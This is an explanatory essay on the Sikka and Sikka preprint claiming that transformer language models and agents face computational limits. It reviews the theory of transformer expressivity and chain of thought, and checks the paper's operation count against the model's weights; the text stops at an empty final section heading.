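# The Sikka paper on the mathematical limits of AI agents

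## What the paper claims, and the terms needed to follow it

*Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* is a six-page preprint posted in July 2025 by Varin Sikka of Stanford University and his father, Vishal Sikka, of the company VianAI Systems. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, perform only a limited amount of computation, that many tasks require more, and that the models will therefore get those tasks wrong. They apply the same limit to AI agents, which use a language model to act on someone's behalf, and add that one agent cannot in general check another's work on such tasks.

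Few people noticed the paper until January 2026, when Wired featured it and other outlets followed. In Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore stressed how low the claimed limit on agents' abilities is. He also emphasized that the elder Sikka was a former chief technology officer of the German software company SAP and had studied under John McCarthy, a founder of the field of artificial intelligence. Technology companies were by then selling agents as their next big product, so a mathematical proof that agents must fail would have been important news.

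The title uses the word "hallucination", which usually means a confident false statement by a model. The Sikkas extend the term to any task that a model carries out incorrectly, even if the answer happens to be right.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Sikkas' example, "walked" splits into "walk" and "ed". Almost all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes step by step. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then go through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. After the last layer, the network uses the last token's vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability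 of coming next, and the program picks one.

That is one forward pass, and it produces one token. To write an answer, the program adds the new token to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The amount of computation in a single pass depends on the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model performed 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a request to explain renewable energy or to solve an equation.

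A model may use many passes to produce a whole answer. Suppose someone asks it for 17 times 24. If the model replies "408" straight away, and "408" happens to be a single token, one pass has done the entire multiplication. If the model first writes that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408, it has generated perhaps thirty tokens in thirty passes. The late passes have less to compute than the single pass did, because the partial results are already in the text and only an addition remains. In general, a model that generates t tokens before its answer has run t passes by then, each over a slightly longer text than the last. (In practice the program stores most of its earlier results, which reduces the computation in each later pass but not the number of passes.) A limit on what one pass can compute therefore doesn't by itself limit what a model can compute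 in a thousand passes, and much of the dispute over the Sikkas' argument is about this difference.

### Chain of thought, reasoning models and agents

The written-out working in the multiplication example is a chain of thought, meaning tokens that a model writes and rereads before it answers. Theorists treat the length of a chain of thought as a resource, like running time. Kolaitis and Sengupta express this length as a function of the input length and ask how much more a transformer can compute as that function grows.

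A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The Sikkas name two that were current in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. A reasoning model uses the same forward pass as other language models, but it makes more passes and has learned to use them differently.

An agent is a system in which a language model acts over many steps towards a goal. Sikka and Sikka have in mind tasks such as booking travel, making payments, filing taxes and managing industrial equipment. Agents usually have tools. To use one, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format such as a few lines of code. The program around the model runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, an agent that has to multiply two fifty-digit numbers can send the calculation to a code interpreter. The multiplication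 then happens outside the network, so it adds no computation to any forward pass. The model still has to write the right request and understand the result.

### How computer scientists measure work

The Sikkas compare the amount of work a model performs with the amount a task requires. Computer scientists measure both by counting elementary steps, and they care mostly about how the count grows with the size of the input, n.

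Adding up a list of n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so a list twice as long takes about twice the work. A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 499,500 for a thousand items and about four times as many for two thousand. For some methods, the number of steps grows far faster. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand at n = 10, a million at n = 20 and a trillion at n = 40, so a faster machine helps little.

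The notation O(f) gives an upper bound, meaning that for large enough inputs the work stays below some constant multiple of f. The simple sort is O(n²), with the factor of one half dropped. Sikka and Sikka put a forward pass over N tokens at O(N²·d), because attention forms on the order of N² pairs of tokens and each pair requires about d multiplications.

This kind of upper bound applies to a particular method, so the n² bound doesn't mean that every way of sorting takes n² steps. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, handles a thousand items in fewer than 9,000 comparisons.

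Showing that a task requires a certain amount of work takes a lower bound, which is a proof that no method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can do the task with less. For example, any correct method for adding a list of n numbers has to look at every number, since one it skipped could change the total, so the work grows at least in proportion to n. Sorting three items takes at least three yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case. The items can be in six different orders, but two comparisons have only four possible outcomes, so a method that stopped after two would treat two different orders alike and get one of them wrong. The same counting shows that sorting a thousand items takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, so merge sort is close to the best that any method based on comparisons can do.

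For most problems nobody has an argument this neat. Matrix multiplication, one of the Sikkas' examples, shows the difficulty. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers by the schoolbook rule takes about n³ steps. Bill Gasarch lists the improvements in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.807 in 1969. It was down to about 2.376 by 1990 and 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI reached 2.25, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), and in November it proved that the exponent can go no lower, at least for methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Gasarch had not considered that anyone might prove this. No matching proof exists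 for methods that may also manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, as real computers can.

A lower bound that nearly everyone believes can turn out to be false. The Sikkas' list of hard tasks includes the standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Experts widely believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 3. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) presented one that takes O(n^2.9995) steps, which Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) credits to Anthropic. The algorithm refutes that belief, although the lower exponent by itself saves less than one percent of the steps on a network of a million points.

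For this reason, the field has long reasoned from assumptions. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds, so they assumed that certain problems are hard and worked out what followed. The proofs of 2026 have narrowed the gap between what is assumed and what is proved, but have not closed it.

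### The time hierarchy theorem

There is one general result about hardness that needs no assumptions, and the Sikkas rest the proof of their own theorem on it. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. In plain words, sufficiently more running time lets computers solve some problems that they could not solve before. There are yes-or-no questions, for example, that a program can settle in about n² steps and that no program can settle in about n. ("Sufficiently" has an exact meaning. On the standard theoretical model of a computer, the larger time limit has to outgrow the smaller one by more than a logarithmic factor.)

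The proof constructs a problem that no program can solve within a chosen time limit. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to give the opposite of the answer that program would produce within the limit when run on its own text. Suppose a program solved this problem and always finished within the limit. Given its own text, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. A slower program can solve the problem by simulating the given program, counting its steps up to the limit, and reversing the result.

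It follows that for every time limit, there are infinitely many problems that cannot be solved within it. The theorem alone does not show that a particular problem, such as matrix multiplication, route planning or filing a tax return, is one of them. That requires a separate lower bound on the time the problem takes. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a program that runs too fast must give wrong answers on some inputs but may well be right on all the others.

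### Solving and checking: P and NP

The Sikkas' second claim is about checking, for which the standard terms are P and NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence.

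Fortnow illustrates the difference between finding a solution and checking one in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose the head of Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to go through, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check whether all 44,850 pairs are friends. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

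In early December 2026, it was still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent, up one point after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow welcomed that result as a major step, but he sees no technique in it that could handle computation in general and considers P versus NP far out of reach "for man or machine".

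The definition of NP requires only that "yes" answers be quick to check, which affects what agents can verify. A list of names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but if there is no such group, no comparably short proof of that is known. Similarly, you can confirm that a delivery route through twenty cities is shorter than 3,000 kilometres by checking that it visits every city and adding up the distances. Confirming that it is the shortest possible route is much harder, and the Sikkas chose this kind of checking for their example.

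## What had been proved about transformers by mid-2025

When the Sikkas posted their preprint, computer scientists had been studying for several years which problems a transformer can solve, given the way it computes. They had proved theorems about models that answer immediately and models that write a chain of thought first, and the results for the two cases are very different. The preprint's 29 references include none of this work, though they do include a proof that hallucination is inevitable, which belongs to a separate line of research.

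### One pass is a shallow circuit

Theorists in this area describe computation with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes some bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in very few steps. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which corresponds to the total work. The depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so the depth corresponds to the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

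TC0 is the class of problems that circuits built from these four kinds of gate can solve with a depth that stays the same for every input length and a size that grows no faster than some power of that length. These circuits can still solve many problems, such as finding the median of a list. A circuit can compare every pair of numbers at once and then count, for each number, how many of the others are smaller. The median is the number with half the list below it. This takes many gates but only a few levels, however long the list is.

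Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and computes mostly products and averages, which circuits with majority gates can compute in a few levels. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth stays the same when a longer prompt makes the circuit wider.

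Designers made transformers process a whole text in parallel because this makes training much quicker. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel will have a similar limit. They note that their theorem applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a transformer may well solve small cases of a problem outside TC0. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that rereads its own output, which a chain of thought requires.

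### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and the task is to work out their final order after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Swapping the first two places and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BACDE and then into BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give ACBDE and then CABDE. Counting how often each instruction occurs therefore isn't enough, because the order of the instructions matters too. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) lists following a chess game, evaluating computer code and tracking entities in a text as tasks with the same structure.

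A circuit can save time by combining instructions in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. A thousand instructions shrink to 500, then to 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of instructions, but a circuit in TC0 has a fixed depth. With four objects or fewer, a circuit can work out the final order in a fixed number of counting steps, because the rearrangements have a property that mathematicians call solvability, which the rearrangements of five objects lack.

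There is a strong reason to think that tracking five objects is beyond TC0, though nobody has proved it. In 1986 David Barrington showed that this task is at least as hard as every problem in the class NC1. Circuits for NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other state-tracking task in this family can therefore be turned into tracking five objects. If TC0 contained that task, it would contain all of NC1, and most theorists doubt that it does. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still unknown in August 2026 whether TC0 is even smaller than P.

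With a chain of thought, the task becomes easy. The model writes down the new order after each instruction (BACDE, then BCADE, and so on), so a list of a thousand instructions takes a thousand short lines. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. There are 120 possible orders, so a network can store the result of every step in a table. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough for this.

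Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tried this with small transformers trained from scratch. Without a chain, the networks mostly got about 20 percent right, the same as guessing a number from one to five. With a chain, they learned the task well. A chain also gives a network more to learn from, so the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to write them down and reread them. Those networks did not learn the task well either.

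*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later measured how many rearrangements a network can track in one pass, using a version of the problem with the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Without a chain, two-layer networks tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. With a chain, four-layer networks were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to about one in 60, the rate expected from guessing.

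By these numbers, the limit on one pass is weaker than it may sound, because it depends on how long the input is compared with the depth of the network. If every layer could carry out one round of pairing, twenty layers would be enough for a million instructions. The theorem guarantees that any given network will fail at some input length, but people may never type a prompt that long.

### What a chain of thought adds

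Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) next took up the case that their first theorem had excluded, transformers that write intermediate tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* compares these transformers with Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine has one or more tapes divided into cells, a head over one cell of each tape, and a fixed number of internal states. In each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol, moves the head by one cell and changes its state, following a fixed table. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, and takes at most polynomially longer.

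In their theorem, n is the length of the input in tokens and t(n) is the number of tokens that the transformer writes before it answers. It has two halves:

- Whatever a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps, some transformer can do with t(n) intermediate tokens.
- Whatever a transformer can do with t(n) intermediate tokens, a Turing machine can do in about t(n)² + n² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

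The second half follows from counting comparisons. The transformer makes n + t(n) passes, one for each token it reads or writes. In each pass, attention compares the newest token with at most n + t(n) others. That makes at most (n + t(n))² comparisons, each involving only short numbers.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 100,000, the first half of the theorem guarantees at least 100,000 steps of a Turing machine, and the second half limits the number to about ten billion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Both figures rise with the length of the chain, whereas the Sikkas' limit depends only on the prompt.

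How much a chain adds depends on how fast its length grows with the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of n, a 1,000-token prompt allows a chain of about ten tokens, and doubling the prompt adds one more. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such a model can solve only problems that a computer could solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, and they knew of no concrete task for which so short a chain would help. Li and colleagues tightened the bound to TC0, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as the current bound. It holds because a circuit of fixed depth can try every possible chain. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form 1,024 chains. The circuit can check them all in parallel, pick out the one the model would have written and take its answer.

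Somewhat longer chains have a similar limit. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) considered a chain whose length grows with the square of the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about 100 tokens for a 1,000-token prompt. They split the chain into about ten blocks of ten tokens. A circuit of fixed depth can handle each block, so the whole chain can compute no more than a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

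With a chain that grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can track the five objects and, more generally, do whatever a device with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once from left to right. It can also do anything a Turing machine does in linear time. Everything it can do is possible in roughly quadratic time and with memory proportional to the input length, n. The memory bound holds because only the text has to be kept from one pass to the next. With a chain of about n² tokens, a transformer can determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

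If the chain may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These include solving systems of linear equations, which one pass cannot do on long inputs unless TC0 equals P. Merrill and Sabharwal described this result as, to their knowledge, the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. But they consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably impractical. At n = 1,000, a chain of n³ tokens would take a billion passes.

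*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) has since shown that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. This is the chain-of-thought counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem that the Sikkas rely on.

### How a transformer imitates a Turing machine

To prove the first half of their theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. Each token records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Because no token holds the whole tape, the transformer has to recover the symbol now under the head before it can produce the next token.

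Kolaitis and Sengupta break this down into three operations. The transformer first adds up all the head's moves so far to get its current position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position and reads the symbol the machine wrote there. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now at cell 1. It was last there in step 2, so the cell holds whatever the machine wrote then. If the head has never been there, the cell is blank or, on the input tape, still holds its original symbol. The network now has the state and the symbol, so it can look up the next step in the machine's table.

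The hard part is adding up the moves, because attention computes averages and not sums. A head at cell 3 is represented as 3/10 after ten steps but as 3/20 after twenty, so the network can't directly match the two positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by storing a pair of numbers, (3/10, 1/10) in the first case and (3/20, 1/20) in the second. Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical after the normalisation step that transformers already contain, which rescales vectors to a standard length.

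Li and colleagues found a similar construction for circuits. With T intermediate tokens, a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate per token. Attention fetches the two values that the gate needs, and the network combines them. The depth of the circuit no longer matters, because every value already written is an input to the next pass. The researchers call problems "inherently serial" if they seem to need a sequence of dependent steps. Besides the task with five objects, they tested repeated squaring and the evaluation of random circuits. In each case a chain greatly improved results, especially for networks with few layers.

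### How long the chain has to be

The constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough, but they don't rule out a transformer that could manage with a shorter one. In February 2025, Amiri, Huang and colleagues published *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, which proved lower bounds on chain length for several basic tasks. The simplest is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is to write "even" or "odd" after each bit, which makes the chain as long as the input. The paper proved that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

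Their proof concerns a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one earlier token. Some of the input bits can be fixed so that all the heads attend to them and to few of the others. If the chain of thought is short compared with the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and so the answer. Many bits are still free, however, and flipping any one of them changes the correct answer but not the transformer's, so the transformer must be wrong on some input.

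The other tasks have similar bounds. To compute the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers, the chain has to grow at least in proportion to n. Amiri and colleagues designed a chain that produces the whole product in about n log n tokens. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is around 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million for the method taught at school. Finding the median also takes a chain of linear length. Deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another takes a chain that grows slightly faster than the number of links. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, on parity and multiplication, and both wrote chains that grew at least linearly.

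Unlike the claim about five objects, these bounds don't rest on any unproved conjecture. But they cover only the worst case, and they apply to the simplified form of attention. The researchers leave open whether a more realistic transformer could use much shorter chains and still be trainable. If it can't, they write, models may need tools or a different architecture even for many problems inside TC0.

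### What the theorems assume

To simulate a Turing machine with a transformer, Merrill and Sabharwal made three assumptions that differ from real transformers. They assumed that an attention head gives equal weight to every token it attends to and none to the others, while real models use softmax, a formula that spreads the weight smoothly. They also let the network normalise a selected part of a vector instead of the whole, and they did not let a token attend to itself. The upper bound on what transformers can do needs none of these assumptions.

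Both halves of the theorem assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. This growth is slow, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. But the assumption matters in theory, because with fixed precision a single pass can no longer count once the text is long enough. Li and colleagues showed that it then falls into AC0, the weaker class that remains when circuits have no majority gates.

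Later work has removed some of these idealisations. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine, given logarithmic precision and an unlimited chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a simulation in which each weight takes one of three values, but the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time limit means building a network with a few more layers.

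Some variants are less capable. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied an older design, which has a separate network for reading the input, under fixed precision and with no information about token positions. Such a model can determine whether a text contains exactly five copies of some token, but not whether it contains more of one token than of another. Writing more tokens doesn't help, because the output either stops or enters a loop in which no token occurs twice. A chain of thought therefore adds power only if the network can locate tokens within its own output.

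### What weights can express and what training finds

All the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out about their own theorem. The negative results hold for any training method, because they show that no choice of weights can solve a given problem.

Parity illustrates the difference. It lies in TC0, and theorists have constructed weights that let certain transformers compute it in one pass. Yet ordinary training fails to find such weights for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the task's sensitivity, since flipping any bit flips the answer. Weights that make the output this sensitive work only within a very narrow range, and training rarely ends up there. When they trained transformers to write the running parity as a chain, the networks succeeded on inputs of up to 500 bits, even if the chain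 recorded only every third step.

The rearrangement experiments show the same thing. For one simpler set of rearrangements, a single pass can in theory be right every time, but the networks that He and colleagues trained without a chain reached only 25 percent accuracy at a length of 128. In another test on the harder set, the networks could write down only some of the intermediate results, such as every second one. They did no better than chance, although they should easily be able to combine two rearrangements in one pass.

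Large general-purpose models can fall far short of what they could express. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, the rearrangement problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt stated the effect of every rotation. With its full chain of thought, the model named the right final orientation in 62 percent of cases after four rotations, 29 percent after eight, and at most 7.5 percent beyond that. The four-layer networks they had trained for this one task made no mistakes on sequences of 128 rotations.

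## July 2025: the Sikkas' argument step by step

To derive their limit, the Sikkas count the operations a model performs to produce a token and compare that number with the number a task requires. Their argument is much shorter than the theorists' and uses no circuits or Turing machines.

### The authors and the preprint

Vishal Sikka is the founder and chief executive of Vianai Systems. He earlier held a leadership post at the Indian technology company Infosys and was an early investor in OpenAI, according to Business Today's *AI Is Just A Tool, Not A Friend* (2026), so his doubts about language models come from inside the industry. The article covers a February 2026 talk in which he still warned against relying blindly on AI output. In the paper, Sikka and his son thank several prominent computer scientists for advice and criticism, including Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing.

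Sikka and Sikka (2025) posted *Hallucination Stations* on 10 July 2025 and revised it on 11 and 15 July. They later cut the original six-sentence abstract to two sentences without changing the claims.

From the start, the preprint's record included the note "to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews". AAAI-26 was the January 2026 meeting of an annual conference on artificial intelligence, whose main track received nearly 29,000 papers, according to AAAI (2026). The Sikkas have no paper in the proceedings issue on the philosophy and ethics of AI, or in the machine learning issue that covers surnames close to theirs. Their paper could still be in another of the 48 issues, such as those on language processing or AI alignment. A summary on an unofficial website, Paper Notes' *Hallucination Stations*, gives AAAI 2026 as the venue, but its writer may have relied on the note. The preprint's record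 lists no conference or journal that published it.

### From the cost of a token to a limit on tasks

The argument starts with the number of operations a model needs to produce one token, which Sikka and Sikka put at N²·d, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the vector representing each token. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 3,072 numbers, that is about three billion operations, and doubling the prompt's length raises it to about twelve billion. The Sikkas acknowledge that a model also performs other operations, but they argue that the N²·d part dominates as prompts get longer.

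Because the number of operations depends only on the prompt's length, a hard task gets no more of them than an easy one described in as many tokens. The Sikkas consider it obvious that nobody can complete a task in fewer steps than it requires. If a prompt describes a task that needs more than N²·d operations, the model can't have carried it out. The model will still produce an answer by picking one likely token after another, but the Sikkas argue that this is not the same as doing the computation.

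They call this an "intuition" at first and support it with three examples:

- **Token composition.** The prompt gives a set of n tokens and asks for every string of k tokens that they can form. There are nᵏ such strings, so the work grows exponentially with k. The Sikkas make the same claim about a prompt that asks only how many strings there are.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The Sikkas write that a model can't correctly carry out the schoolbook method, with its n³ steps, if the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of its vocabulary.
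- **Agents.** People can hand any of these tasks to an agent, and since the agent uses a language model to do the work, the Sikkas apply the same limit to it.

The Sikkas list other demanding computations from practical work, including some ways of joining database tables, simulating fluid flow, and determining which states a system of parallel processes can reach. The list mixes problems with particular methods for solving them, such as the standard shortest-path algorithm.

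### Why one agent can't check another

In the example about agents, the Sikkas also argue that checking a solution is often harder than producing it. They are replying to companies, which often propose having a second agent review the first one's work.

They illustrate this with the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Suppose an agent claims that a route is the shortest. Without shortcuts, a checker has to compare it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, a number that grows faster than any exponential function with a fixed base. The Sikkas state that this count assumes the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations.

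They see the same difficulty in routing delivery vehicles, packing goods into bins and scheduling airline crews. They also mention model checking, in which a program checks every state that a piece of hardware or software can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. They find this case especially relevant because writing and verifying software is among the most common uses of language models.

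In the general version, agent A₁ proposes a solution to a problem of complexity O(n³) or higher, and agent A₂ has to verify it. A₂ can perform only O(N²·d) operations. The Sikkas assume that a reliable check would in general take at least as long as solving the problem, about n³ steps, and conclude that A₂ can't in general verify the solution reliably.

### Theorem 1, its proof and its corollary

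According to Theorem 1, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if it is given a prompt of length N that contains a computational task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N.

The Sikkas distinguish N from n in a footnote to their token example. N is the number of tokens in the whole prompt, and n is the number in the given set. A prompt that lists 50 tokens and adds 20 tokens of instructions has n = 50 and N = 70. Because the list is part of the prompt, n is always smaller than N.

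The proof is two sentences long. The Sikkas first recall the time hierarchy theorem, using n² and n as examples of a larger and a smaller time limit. They then treat O(N²·d) as the smaller limit. They write that infinitely many tasks take longer than this and that language models will not carry them out correctly. They include the tasks from their examples in this group, although the hierarchy theorem alone doesn't establish that those tasks belong there.

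The Sikkas add a corollary that people can give agents tasks whose results no language model can correctly verify. To prove it, they argue that many verification tasks take more than O(N²·d) time and refer back to their examples. Paper Notes has a stronger version, in which an agent can carry out the task and only the checking is impossible. The Sikkas wrote only that someone can give the task to an agent, so their corollary would hold even if the agent always failed.

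In the discussion, the Sikkas offer another argument, which doesn't need the hierarchy theorem. Someone could ask a model to perform any one task that involves X floating-point operations, where X is larger than the number the model performs in responding. For a 17-token prompt and a one-token reply from the Llama model they measured, X could be 110 billion. The model certainly can't comply, but such a prompt specifies only an amount of work. A person who asks for a product or a route wants a particular result and rarely cares how many operations it took.

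### What the Sikkas count as a hallucination

The theorem's "unavoidably" is easy to misread because the Sikkas use "hallucinate" broadly. Their introduction uses "hallucinate" in its ordinary sense, and only the discussion explains that they also count answers that happen to be right as hallucinations.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain route through twenty cities is the shortest, and the model correctly answers "yes" without comparing the alternatives. By the Sikkas' definition, the model has still hallucinated.

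Under this definition, the theorem allows that some answers to a hard enough task can be correct. Correct answers alone couldn't refute it, since a defender could call each one an accident. The Sikkas make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they call models "incapable" of such tasks, than in the discussion, where they write that a model will "in general" respond incorrectly. A company can't use any of these statements to work out how often an agent will get a tax return wrong.

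### What the Sikkas concede

The paper ends with more modest advice than its theorem might suggest. The Sikkas call for "extreme care" in applying language models to problems that require accuracy or have non-trivial complexity. They also describe several ways to reduce the limits, including building composite systems, in which a language model is one component, and supplementing or constraining the model with more rigorous methods. For the latter, they cite AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model with a symbolic reasoning program. They also cite the website of Vianai, Vishal Sikka's company.

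The Sikkas apply their theorem to any "LLM-based agent", but their argument assumes that all of an agent's computation takes place inside the language model. When an agent uses a tool, some of the computation happens outside the model, so the theorem can apply at most to agents that work without tools.

According to Paper Notes, the paper also accepts that several models working together may achieve things that a single one can't, an idea the summary links to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. By the Sikkas' method of counting, a fixed number of models wouldn't be enough. Ten models that each read the same prompt once perform ten times as many operations as one, but a constant factor doesn't change O(N²·d). The number of models, or of messages between them, would have to grow with the size of the task.

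The Sikkas are more skeptical of reasoning models. They doubt that the extra tokens these models generate close the gap, but they present this as an intuition and leave a more rigorous analysis to later work.

### Checking the operation count

The paper's only measurement is the count of 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It illustrates that the number of operations doesn't depend on the prompt's content, as the network's design would suggest, since every token passes through the same matrices whatever it means.

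The measured count doesn't fit the formula N²·d, however. This model represents each token as a vector of 3,072 numbers, according to the web page *Llama 3.2 3B Architecture Visualization*, so for 17 tokens, N²·d is 17² × 3,072 = 887,808. The measured count is about 123,000 times as large.

Nearly all of it comes from the model's weights, the numbers in those matrices that training has set. When the network processes a token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A pass therefore takes about two operations per weight for every token in the prompt. The dimensions on the web page give these totals:

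| Part of the network | Weights | Operations for 17 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices in 28 layers | 704,643,072 | 23.96 billion |
| Feed-forward matrices in 28 layers | 2,113,929,216 | 71.87 billion |
| Output matrix for the vocabulary | 394,002,432 | 13.40 billion |
| Total | 3,212,574,720 | 109.23 billion |

The feed-forward matrices transform each token's vector separately. The output matrix turns the final vectors into scores for the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. (A matrix of the same size turns tokens into vectors at the start, but this only involves looking up rows, not multiplying.) The total number of weights matches the 3.21 billion parameters listed in PromptLayer's *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct*. At two operations per weight per token, 17 tokens take 109,227,540,480 operations, which is within 0.02 percent of the Sikkas' figure.

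The comparisons between tokens, which are the source of the N² in the Sikkas' formula, add very little at this length. If every token attends to every other in all 28 layers, they take about 99 million operations, including the averaging afterward. If the program skips the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one, they take about 53 million. The Sikkas' figure is only 16 million higher than the number of operations for the weights, so it seems to leave out most or all of the operations that the N² represents.

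The Sikkas are right that the quadratic part of the computation becomes the larger part for long prompts. The number of operations for the weights grows in proportion to N, and the number for the comparisons grows with N². In this model, the comparisons start to require more operations than the weights at around 19,000 tokens, or about 37,000 if the program skips comparisons with later tokens. For much shorter prompts the total is close to linear, so a prompt of 34 tokens would take about twice as many operations as one of 17, not four times as many. The Sikkas report only one prompt length, which isn't enough to show how the number of operations grows.

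N²·d greatly underestimates the work a model does in one pass over a short prompt. A task that takes a billion operations is far beyond N²·d for 17 tokens, but a billion is less than one percent of the operations the model actually performs. The model may still be unable to do the task, because its operations follow a fixed pattern and most of them run in parallel.

The measured figure is also consistent with a single pass over the prompt, which produces only the first token of the answer. If the program stores its earlier results, each further token takes about 6.4 billion operations. A 1,000-token answer then takes about 6.5 trillion operations in total, about 60 times the number in the paper.

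## Whether the proof supports the theorem

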